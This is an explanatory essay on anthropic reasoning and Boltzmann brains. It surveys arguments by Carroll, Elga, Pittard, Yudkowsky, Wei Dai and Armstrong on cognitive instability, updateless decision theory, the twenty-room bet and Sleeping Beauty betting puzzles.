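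Yudkowsky made much the same point in 2026 to a commenter who argued that believing you are a Boltzmann brain does a Boltzmann brain no good and does an ordinary person harm. Deciding that it would be useful to believe you will win the lottery doesn't make you win. Usefulness can't explain the order we see, and believing in order is useful only if the order is real. The commenter answered that resolving not to believe you are a Boltzmann brain also makes your later beliefs more accurate, since only ordinary people last long enough to have any. Even if so, the question was what to believe now, and if most of the people in your position are Boltzmann brains, most of those who make the resolution are wrong when they make it.

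### A belief that discredits its own evidence

Carroll's reply doesn't depend on usefulness. If you conclude from physics that you are probably a random fluctuation, then your knowledge of physics probably fluctuated into your head too, and you have no reason to trust it or the reasoning you based on it. Carroll calls such a theory cognitively unstable, because it can't be true while you have good grounds for believing it. He concedes that it might still be true, and that no evidence could count against it, since the evidence might be a fluctuation too. He proposes giving any cosmology dominated by Boltzmann brains a prior probability of zero, or very close to it.

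Carroll comes to this after rejecting the kind of update Yudkowsky relies on, and he explains why with an example from Hartle and Srednicki. Suppose there is an even chance that life arose on Jupiter, and that if it did, a trillion intelligent creatures live there now. Under SSA with a wide reference class, the fact that you are human makes it less than 1% likely that they exist, even though nobody has looked. Carroll therefore compares himself only with observers who have the same data, and in a fluctuating universe nearly all of those observers are fluctuations. This means he can't use the order he observes as evidence against the theory, so he has to reject it on other grounds. Someone who answers 50% might hope to reject the random-experience hypothesis in the same way.

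In *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, Elga (2025) argues that the instability is an illusion. In the paper's example, you take a pill from a bottle that you think contains aspirin, then read the label. It says the pills are Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles. If you took Labelscramble, you can't trust the label, but if you didn't, you can trust it, and it says you did. Neither belief seems stable, but comparing how likely you were to see that label in each case resolves the puzzle.

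Suppose you were certain beforehand that the bottle was correctly labelled and that nothing else could affect your eyesight. Then you could see those words only if you had taken the drug, so you should be sure you took it, even though you can no longer trust your eyes. Now suppose the drug makes people see 100 random characters, and a mislabelled bottle still carries the name of some real drug. Random characters are nearly always gibberish, so a readable label is almost conclusive evidence that you did not take Labelscramble and that somebody mislabelled the bottle.

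Elga thinks an ordered experience is like the readable label. Boltzmann brains probably have a far wider range of experiences than humans do, so any particular human experience is much less likely for a Boltzmann brain. Having such an experience can therefore favour a small universe without Boltzmann brains, even if part of the experience is astronomical evidence for a large one. Elga acknowledges that this analysis assumes a rule similar to SSA. The no-update answer gives your experience a probability of 1 in any universe large enough to contain it, so a readable label would no longer count against the drug. Elga also considers a case where the evidence is far more likely if you are a Boltzmann brain than on any rival hypothesis. He finds the case implausible, but says that confidence that you are a Boltzmann brain would then be perfectly stable, because it would rest on comparing likelihoods,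 not on trusting your memory. If that is right, people who answer 50% can't rely on instability to avoid concluding that they are Boltzmann brains. They could still refuse to spread their credence evenly over their duplicates, which would let them consistently believe that the universe is large and that they are human.

Pittard, in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, agrees with Carroll that you can't rationally conclude you are probably a Boltzmann brain, because your only grounds would be what human scientists have reported, and a Boltzmann brain knows nothing about human scientists. But Pittard thinks this answers the wrong worry. If you seem to remember a scientific consensus that most brains in your exact state are Boltzmann brains, that consensus may be real and correct, in which case treating yourself as equally likely to be any of those brains implies that you are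 probably a Boltzmann brain. The consensus may also be real but mistaken, or it may not exist, and you are dreaming or the victim of an elaborate conspiracy.

You can go on trusting your view of the world only if the consensus is mistaken, and that becomes harder to believe as the apparent evidence improves. Pittard argues that if the evidence seemed as strong as the evidence that there are many galaxies, it might be more reasonable to conclude that you are somehow being deceived. He concedes that present cosmology is too unsettled to put anyone in that position. Still, his argument limits what Carroll can achieve by assigning Boltzmann brains a prior of zero. This rules out one explanation of the evidence, but the credence must be assigned to other explanations, and some of it may go to other kinds of deception.

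Carroll's objection also applies less directly to the 2009 argument, because Yudkowsky recommended the random-experience hypothesis for its simplicity, not on astronomical evidence. To undermine an argument from simplicity, you have to doubt your ability to reason as well as your memories. A 2026 commenter raised that doubt, arguing that a Boltzmann brain may appear with false rules of logic and its conclusions already formed, so we should give zero probability to being one. Another commenter, Dweomite, asked why the same argument wouldn't rule out being drunk, dreaming or merely human. The answer was that people can check their reasoning against how well it works in life, although a Boltzmann brain could have memories of success by chance.

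### Nobody drew you at random

*Boltzmann brains, like Doomsday, require no explaining*, a LessWrong post written within a week of Yudkowsky's restatement, rejects the update itself. It uses the example of a deck that is equally likely to have any number of cards from 1 to 100. If someone draws a card at random and it is number 1, the probability that the deck has only one card rises from 1% to 19%. The doomsday argument treats your place in the order of human births as such a draw, but the post argues that nobody drew you. In its example, the 42nd man is called Dams Ouglas. The probability that Dams was the 42nd man is 1 however many people ever live, because the name and the number pick out the same person. The case would be different if God had taken your soul from a factory and put it in a body chosen at random.

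The author says the same of ordered experience, which amounts to the no-update answer with a diagnosis of where its opponents go wrong.

The diagnosis fits people who already know which observer they are, but not the copies who wake in the dark in Yudkowsky's rooms. Those copies don't yet know whether "the copy in the red room" refers to them, so they can learn something when the light comes on, even though nobody picked them at random. The reply is weaker for ordered experience, because nobody waits to find out whether their experience will be ordered. To apply the reply there, you have to imagine not knowing something you have always known.

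### Waiting to see whether order lasts

In *A relatively brief explanation of Boltzmann Brains*, Yudkowsky offers a test that seems to need no such exercise. Even among Boltzmann brains whose experience is ordered now, most will see chaos within moments. So someone who says "But I don't believe in anthropic reasoning" is, he argues, predicting that their own experience is about to become chaotic. When it doesn't, an extremely strong prediction of the hypothesis has failed. This goes further than the 2009 post, where he granted that a believer could consistently keep the belief after any number of ordered moments.

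A commenter on *Boltzmann brains, like Doomsday, require no explaining* turned the test into an experiment in which you wait fifteen seconds and see what happens, and compared it to a coin toss where heads leaves you alone and tails almost certainly gets you killed. If you are still alive, the coin probably landed heads. The post's author replied that this assumes a coin toss, and we have no reason to think the universe involves one. Another reader objected that you could be a Boltzmann brain that falsely remembers doing the experiment.

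If you carry your credences forward from one moment to the next, the test works. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance, if everyone is a Boltzmann brain, that an ordered experience like yours stays ordered for one more moment. If order is certain to continue in an ordinary universe, then after $n$ ordered moments

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\varepsilon^{\,n}.$$

If you start out thinking the Boltzmann hypothesis is a trillion times more probable than its rival, and $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, five ordered moments bring the odds to a thousand to one against the Boltzmann hypothesis. The test is much weaker against World C, which also has ordinary people. About one in $10^5$ of the people there with ordered experience are ordinary, and they pass every time, so continued order cannot lower the odds of World C by more than a factor of about $10^5$.

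Even this requires you to assume that you are a typical member of the group that shares your present experience. Someone who rejects all such assumptions can still reply, as the believer did in 2009, that the hypothesis passed.

The test fails if you assess each moment's memories afresh. Carroll shows this in an imagined conversation between two scientists. One looks through a radio telescope twice, a second apart, sees the microwave background both times, and concludes that she isn't a fluctuation. Her colleague replies that in a fluctuating universe, nearly everyone who believes they have just done this is a fluctuation. A brain that remembers fifteen quiet seconds requires a far smaller fluctuation than one that lives through them, so false memories of passing the test vastly outnumber true ones.

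In a question session in December 2022, a listener told Carroll that every further second of starlight ought to count heavily against a universe of fluctuations. Carroll agreed that such a universe predicts chaos next. But if chaos doesn't come, he said, it would still be overwhelmingly likely in that universe that everything you see had just fluctuated into existence. Recounting this in the 2026 thread, the listener objected that Carroll had based a theory's credence on the number of fluctuations it contains. The objection is fair, since a theory shouldn't get a higher prior just for containing more fluctuations. But the listener's test still fails, because remembering that the starlight continued doesn't show that it did.

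Yudkowsky allows for this when he says that the refutation holds only to the extent that your memories can ever refute a physical theory. Carrying a credence forward also depends on memory, since a newly formed brain could falsely remember what it believed a minute ago. But you don't need memory to make a prediction. If you believe now that you are a Boltzmann brain and that you are typical of the brains in your present state, you should expect chaos in the next moment. Hardly anyone expects it, and Yudkowsky can point this out before the fifteen seconds begin.

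## The opposite argument: why updating leads to inconsistent choices

Yudkowsky presented *Forcing Anthropics* as a follow-up to *Anthropic Reasoning in UDT*, a LessWrong post by Wei Dai, who had earlier devised UDASSA. In that post Dai stops asking which observer you are. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is Dai's proposal to choose the policy that looks best before any evidence arrives, instead of updating and then choosing. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action for every situation you might meet, and its value is

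$$V(\pi)=\sum_w P(w)\,U(w,\pi).$$

Here $P(w)$ is your prior credence in world $w$, which stays fixed whatever you see. $U(w,\pi)$ is how good you would consider $w$ if everyone in it who decides the way you do followed $\pi$.

Dai applied this to Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher. He gave the two theories equal priors and supposed that an experiment to decide between them costs one dollar. If people skip the experiment and wrongly assume the larger universe, a power plant built on that theory explodes and kills someone. In UDT you don't update on your own existence, so the theories stay at even odds. But your decision procedure runs about a trillion times as often in the larger universe, so skipping the experiment saves a trillion people a dollar each for every person it kills.

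Whether that is a good trade is an ethical question. If you think enough small savings can outweigh a death, you skip the experiment, just as a believer in SIA would. One commenter cared only about whichever world was real, wanted to pay the dollar, and took this as a sign of having rejected SIA all along. Under SIA, the number of observers affects your credence. Here it affects $U$ instead, and you decide how much it counts.

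### Twenty rooms and one bet

Yudkowsky posted *Outlawing Anthropics* on 8 September 2009, the day after *Forcing Anthropics*. Its thought experiment has twenty rooms instead of a billion and one. If the logical coin comes up heads, 18 copies of you wake in green rooms and 2 in red. If it comes up tails, 2 wake in green rooms and 18 in red. When you wake in a green room, your probability of heads stays at 50% if you don't update and rises to 90% if you do.

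Suppose you say 90%. The experimenter now asks every copy in a green room whether to pay \$1 to each copy in a green room and take \$3 from each copy in a red one. The deal goes ahead only if they all say yes. You care about all your copies equally, and each dollar is worth the same to you. Because the copies are identical, you can expect them all to give the same answer. (For agents who would ignore this, Yudkowsky suggests fining everyone \$50 if the answers conflict.)

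The deal is worth $18-6=\$12$ to the copies as a group on heads, and $2-54=-\$52$ on tails. On waking in a green room, you calculate

$$0.9\times12+0.1\times(-52)=+\$5.60,$$

so you say yes. Before going to sleep, you would have calculated the value of that same answer as

$$0.5\times12+0.5\times(-52)=-\$20.$$

You would want your copies to refuse, but you know that they will accept. If you could rewrite your mind beforehand, you would make yourself stop updating on the colour of the room. If anyone who had a particular way of making decisions would want to get rid of it, Yudkowsky considers that a compelling objection to it.

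Yudkowsky at first suspected that the sum counted the green copies twice, once in the probability and once in the winnings. So he built a version with no winnings to share, in which the agent cares only about paperclips. If the copies in green rooms all accept, the experimenter creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. The deal is worth $0.9-0.3=+0.6$ paperclips to an agent who has woken in a green room, but it was worth $0.5-1.5=-1$ beforehand.

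A reader asked why the coin had to be logical. If a quantum event decides and both outcomes happen in different branches of reality, there are forty copies, and accepting loses them a total of \$40, so refusing is clearly right. If a digit of pi decides, one outcome is impossible, but you don't know which. It is then less obvious that copies who could never have existed should still affect your choice once you have seen a green wall.

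Yudkowsky now had an argument against each answer. He wrote that we could drop anthropic reasoning, "relax, and conclude that we are Boltzmann brains", but he found that conclusion no easier to accept than he had the day before.

### The same conflict with marbles

A commenter called Psy-Kosh pointed out that the puzzle doesn't need copies. In his version, twenty people first agree on a strategy. A logical coin then selects one of two buckets, one with 18 green marbles and 2 red, and one with 2 green and 18 red. Each person draws a marble without replacement and sees only their own. Everyone with a green marble then votes on the same deal. Its expected value is again +\$5.60 after drawing green and −\$20 before. Psy-Kosh argued that if this conflict rules out anthropic updates, it also rules out ordinary Bayesian updates about logical facts.

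Yudkowsky called this an extremely good point and agreed that anyone who draws a green marble should be 90% confident that the bucket is mostly green. The bet therefore can't show that 90% is the wrong credence, because it leads to the same inconsistency in the marble case, where 90% is clearly right.

Psy-Kosh's version doesn't prove that the copies should update, though. Its twenty people existed before the draw, and each could have got either colour. Someone who thinks that nobody draws you at random when you are a copy can still answer 90% for the marbles and 50% for the rooms. But they need another argument for the 50%, because the bet no longer supports it.

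The source of the conflict is that a whole group makes one decision, and the size of the group depends on the coin. There are 18 deciders on heads and 2 on tails, and each of them treats the group's entire gain or loss as the result of their own answer. The \$5.60 is what you get by counting the result once per decider and then dividing by the average number of deciders:

$$\frac{0.5\times18\times12+0.5\times2\times(-52)}{0.5\times18+0.5\times2}=\frac{56}{10}=5.60.$$

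Yudkowsky's suspicion of double counting was therefore nearly right. In the paperclip version, the copies no longer receive the payoff, but 18 of them still vote if the coin lands heads and 2 if it lands tails.

Bostrom suggested a remedy to him in conversation, which is to divide the responsibility. If the coin came up heads, you are one of 18 who created the paperclip, so you take credit for 1/18 of it. If it came up tails, you are one of two who destroyed three, so you take the blame for half of them. The deal is then worth

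$$0.9\times\frac{1}{18}-0.1\times\frac{3}{2}=-0.1,$$

and you refuse, as you would have wanted beforehand. This works in general. Updating multiplies the weight of each world by the number of deciders in it, and dividing the responsibility takes the same number out again. Yudkowsky's first reaction was "Ewwww", though he wasn't comfortable being a Boltzmann brain either. One can see why he disliked it. The deal needs a unanimous yes, so every voter could have stopped it alone, and it is odd to call such a person 1/18 responsible.

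Changing the marble game slightly makes the division look more natural. Suppose the organiser counts only one vote, picked at random from those of the people with green marbles. You draw green, which gives odds of 9 to 1 for the mostly green bucket. You then learn that the organiser picked yours, which had a chance of 1/18 if there were 18 green marbles and 1/2 if there were two. The odds become

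$$\frac{9}{1}\times\frac{1/18}{1/2}=1,$$

so you are back at 50% and refuse the deal. Here Bostrom's fractions are ordinary likelihoods, and updating on everything you know removes the conflict.

In the original game, an agent can also refuse while believing 90%, provided it treats the other votes as fixed. Leave out the fine, and suppose each of the others says yes with probability $q$. Your vote matters only if they all do, so saying yes gains you

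$$0.9\,q^{17}\times12-0.1\,q\times52.$$

This is positive only when $q$ is above about 95.5%. If you expect the others to refuse, your vote changes nothing and you may as well refuse too. Everyone refusing is therefore stable, and so is everyone accepting, even though accepting is worse for everyone on average. An updating agent must accept because of the \$5.60 calculation only if it also treats its choice as determining what all the others do.

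In *Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory*, Ape in the coat (2023) adds a second bet to the same game. Each person may also guess how the coin landed, winning \$10 if right and losing \$10 if wrong, with no effect on anyone else. Someone who sees green should guess heads, since a 90% chance of being right makes the guess worth \$8 on average, but should still vote against the group's deal. Ape in the coat explains this by separating two facts. "I see green" is more likely if the coin landed heads. The group's policy depends instead on "somebody sees green and gets to vote", which is certain either way and so is no evidence about the coin.

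This greatly weakens the case against updating. The bet shows that you shouldn't multiply an updated credence by the full result of a joint decision, at least if you want your choices to match the plan you would have made beforehand. It doesn't show that the credence is wrong. The two posts therefore pose less of a dilemma than Yudkowsky feared, because you can say 90% in the green room and still refuse the bet. Yudkowsky himself didn't keep to the ban on updating, since his 2026 post relies on an anthropic update.

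### Why bets do not settle the credence

Readers of *Forcing Anthropics* had already shown why we can't find the right credence by asking what odds a sensible person would accept. One reader imagined giving every copy in the billion-room puzzle \$1,000 and offering those in red rooms a bet that costs \$1,000 and pays \$1,001 if the digit is 0. A person who put the chance of a 0 at 50% and was betting only for themselves would refuse, because they would expect to lose \$499.50.

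But suppose you are choosing a policy for all the copies, and you still put the chance at 50%. If the digit is 0, a billion copies win a dollar each. If it is 1, a single copy loses \$1,000, which is about a ten-thousandth of a cent per copy when spread over a billion copies. Accepting the bet therefore gains about 50 cents per copy on average. Someone who saw you accept but didn't know about the other copies would infer that you were more than 99.9% sure the digit was 0. The commenter concluded that, given your values, there is an answer to what odds you should accept, but wasn't sure there is one to what credence you should have.

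Another commenter tried a scoring rule, which is a standard way to get people to report their true credence. You state a probability $X$ for some claim, and you receive $\ln X$ units of value if it is true and $\ln(1-X)$ if it is false. A lone player does best on average by stating exactly what they believe. Now let all 1,000,000,001 copies play, each stating a probability that most copies are in rooms of their own colour. A billion of them are in the majority and one is not. If a share $c$ of your concern goes to the billion, you want them all to state the $X$ that maximises

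$$c\ln X+(1-c)\ln(1-X),$$

and that is $X=c$.

If you care about the billion as a group as much as about the one, the best answer is 50%, which scores about −0.69, while a billion to one scores about −10. If you care about every copy equally, a billion to one is better, because it scores −0.000000022 and 50% still scores −0.69. The commenter was tempted to conclude that probability itself depends on what you value, but then thought of a case that made this look absurd. Suppose you will turn into an evil twin whom you hate, and the twin will play this game by giving a probability that the sky is blue. You would want the twin to say 0%, because that brings an infinite loss, but this doesn't make the sky less likely to be blue.

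The evil twin case shows that when several people play, the best answer depends on both what is true and whose score you care about. You can't work out from a bet or score of this kind how much each contributed to the answer.

### What a policy leaves you to expect

Dai's reply to the Boltzmann brain problem avoids credences. An agent that runs UDT wouldn't conclude that it was or wasn't a Boltzmann brain, because the same decision procedure runs in both Boltzmann brains and ordinary ones, and the agent is "always both". It could only say that most of the value it can create lies near the ordinary brains, so it acts as though it were ordinary. People who call the belief that they are Boltzmann brains useless act the same way, but they still have to give that belief some credence.

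Another commenter thought that refusing to update blocks the inference in Yudkowsky's first post. Concluding that you are a Boltzmann brain means giving more weight to one kind of observer, which someone who refuses to update won't do. Such a person can't disprove that they are a Boltzmann brain, but has no reason to be disturbed by the possibility, however many brains the chaos produces. This is a fair reply to the argument from numbers, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's argument from simplicity, which favours the random-experience hypothesis before anyone counts observers.

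UDT also gives no answer to someone who wants to know what they are about to see. Yudkowsky turned to that question in *The Anthropic Trilemma*, posted on 27 September 2009. Suppose you are a computer program with a ticket in a quantum lottery, and the odds against winning are a billion to one. You arrange to be paused before the draw. If you win, the computer makes a trillion copies of you, runs them for ten seconds and merges them again. If copies add to the amount of experience, the winning branch briefly outweighs the losing ones by about a thousand to one, and you should expect to wake up having won.

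Yudkowsky lists five responses and is not satisfied with any of them. You can accept that this works, which gives you something like psychic powers. You can follow Bostrom's suggestion and expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen, but then your expectations break the rules of probability. You can deny that it means anything to expect your own future rather than somebody else's. You can deny that copies add weight, but in a universe big enough to contain every experience somewhere, this brings back the Boltzmann brain problem. Or you can note that quantum branches keep the same total weight when they split and merge, though nobody knows how to apply such a rule to computer programs.

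Dai answered that UDT removes the puzzle for an agent built to use it, but not for people, because much of what people want is about what they will experience. Suppose someone is going to torture you in an hour. Before you can write down the $U$ that UDT needs, you have to decide whether to spend the hour making copies of yourself who will escape the torture, so that you can expect to be one of them. Twelve years later, when another reader asked about progress, Dai knew of none that was significant and had mostly stopped working on the problem.

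In 2012, Yudkowsky wrote that every claimed solution he had met seemed to imply that he should expect his experience to dissolve into chaos in the next instant. A reader replied with a version of the uselessness objection, arguing that expecting something is a mental act, so you should judge it by its benefits as well as by the probabilities. A critic objected that "Should I expect this?" normally means "Would I be right to expect this?" Yudkowsky was asking the second question. The reader granted that you might be right to expect chaos, so the two no longer disagreed about that question, but he said that being right would make no difference to anything you do.

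### Acting without the credence, or keeping it

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, worked out in detail how an agent can choose well with no anthropic probabilities at all. Take again the fair coin that creates one person on heads and two on tails. Each person may buy, for £$x$, a coupon that pays £1 if the coin came up tails. An agent that adds up everyone's gains values the policy of buying at

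$$\tfrac12\times2(1-x)-\tfrac12x=1-\tfrac32x,$$

so it pays up to £2/3, as if it believed SIA. An agent that cares about the average gain values the policy at $\tfrac12(1-x)-\tfrac12x=\tfrac12-x$ and pays up to £1/2, as if it believed SSA. Both agree that the coin is fair and neither has any view about which person it is.

Even the reference class problem has a counterpart in Armstrong's theory. If the averaging agent also cares about a large number of outsiders, the most it will pay rises from £1/2 toward £2/3, because adding one more person barely changes the size of the population. Armstrong sees the failure of betting arguments to separate SSA from SIA as a strong reason to think that probability is the wrong tool for these cases. His theory can also handle infinitely many observers, provided the agent's values are bounded or its options finite. But it can't be used to predict whether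 your next moment will be orderly, because it assigns no probability to being one observer rather than another.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) takes the other side and keeps the updated credence. EDT, or evidential decision theory, tells you to judge an act by what you would expect to follow if you learned that you had done it, so an agent that uses it counts the matching choices of its copies. The essay considers a pair of bets from the philosopher Rachael Briggs that costs such an agent money for certain. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and wakes once if a fair coin lands heads, or twice, with no memory of the first time, if it lands tails. With small sums filled in, the bets are:

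| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Offered on Sunday | +\$15.20 | −\$14.90 |
| Offered at each waking | −\$19.90 | +\$5.10, twice |
| Total if she takes every bet | −\$4.70 | −\$4.70 |

The Sunday bet is worth 15 cents on average. On waking, Beauty uses SIA and puts heads at 1/3. She also uses EDT and knows that she makes the same choice at both tails awakenings, so she counts the tails winnings twice and values the second bet at $\tfrac13(-19.90)+\tfrac23(10.20)\approx+\$0.17$. She accepts every bet and loses \$4.70 however the coin lands. If she counted only the current bet, she would turn it down.

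The essay replies that Beauty can avoid the loss if she can commit herself on Sunday, because she has nothing to update on yet and can see that the full set of bets loses. If she can't, then when she wakes she has reason to think tails more likely, and she no longer has the point of view from which the combination of bets looked bad. The essay also argues that it would be strange to adjust how much you learn from an observation to suit your decision theory or how much you care about your copies. Dai objected in the comments that agents able to bind their future selves would mostly stop updating, so it would be odd if updating were correct and hardly anyone did it. The author answered that those agents would be keeping commitments he had never made.

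According to this defence, in the twenty-room case you should promise beforehand to refuse the deal, but if you made no promise and wake in a green room, you should accept it. The conflict that Yudkowsky found remains, but on this view it doesn't count against saying 90%.
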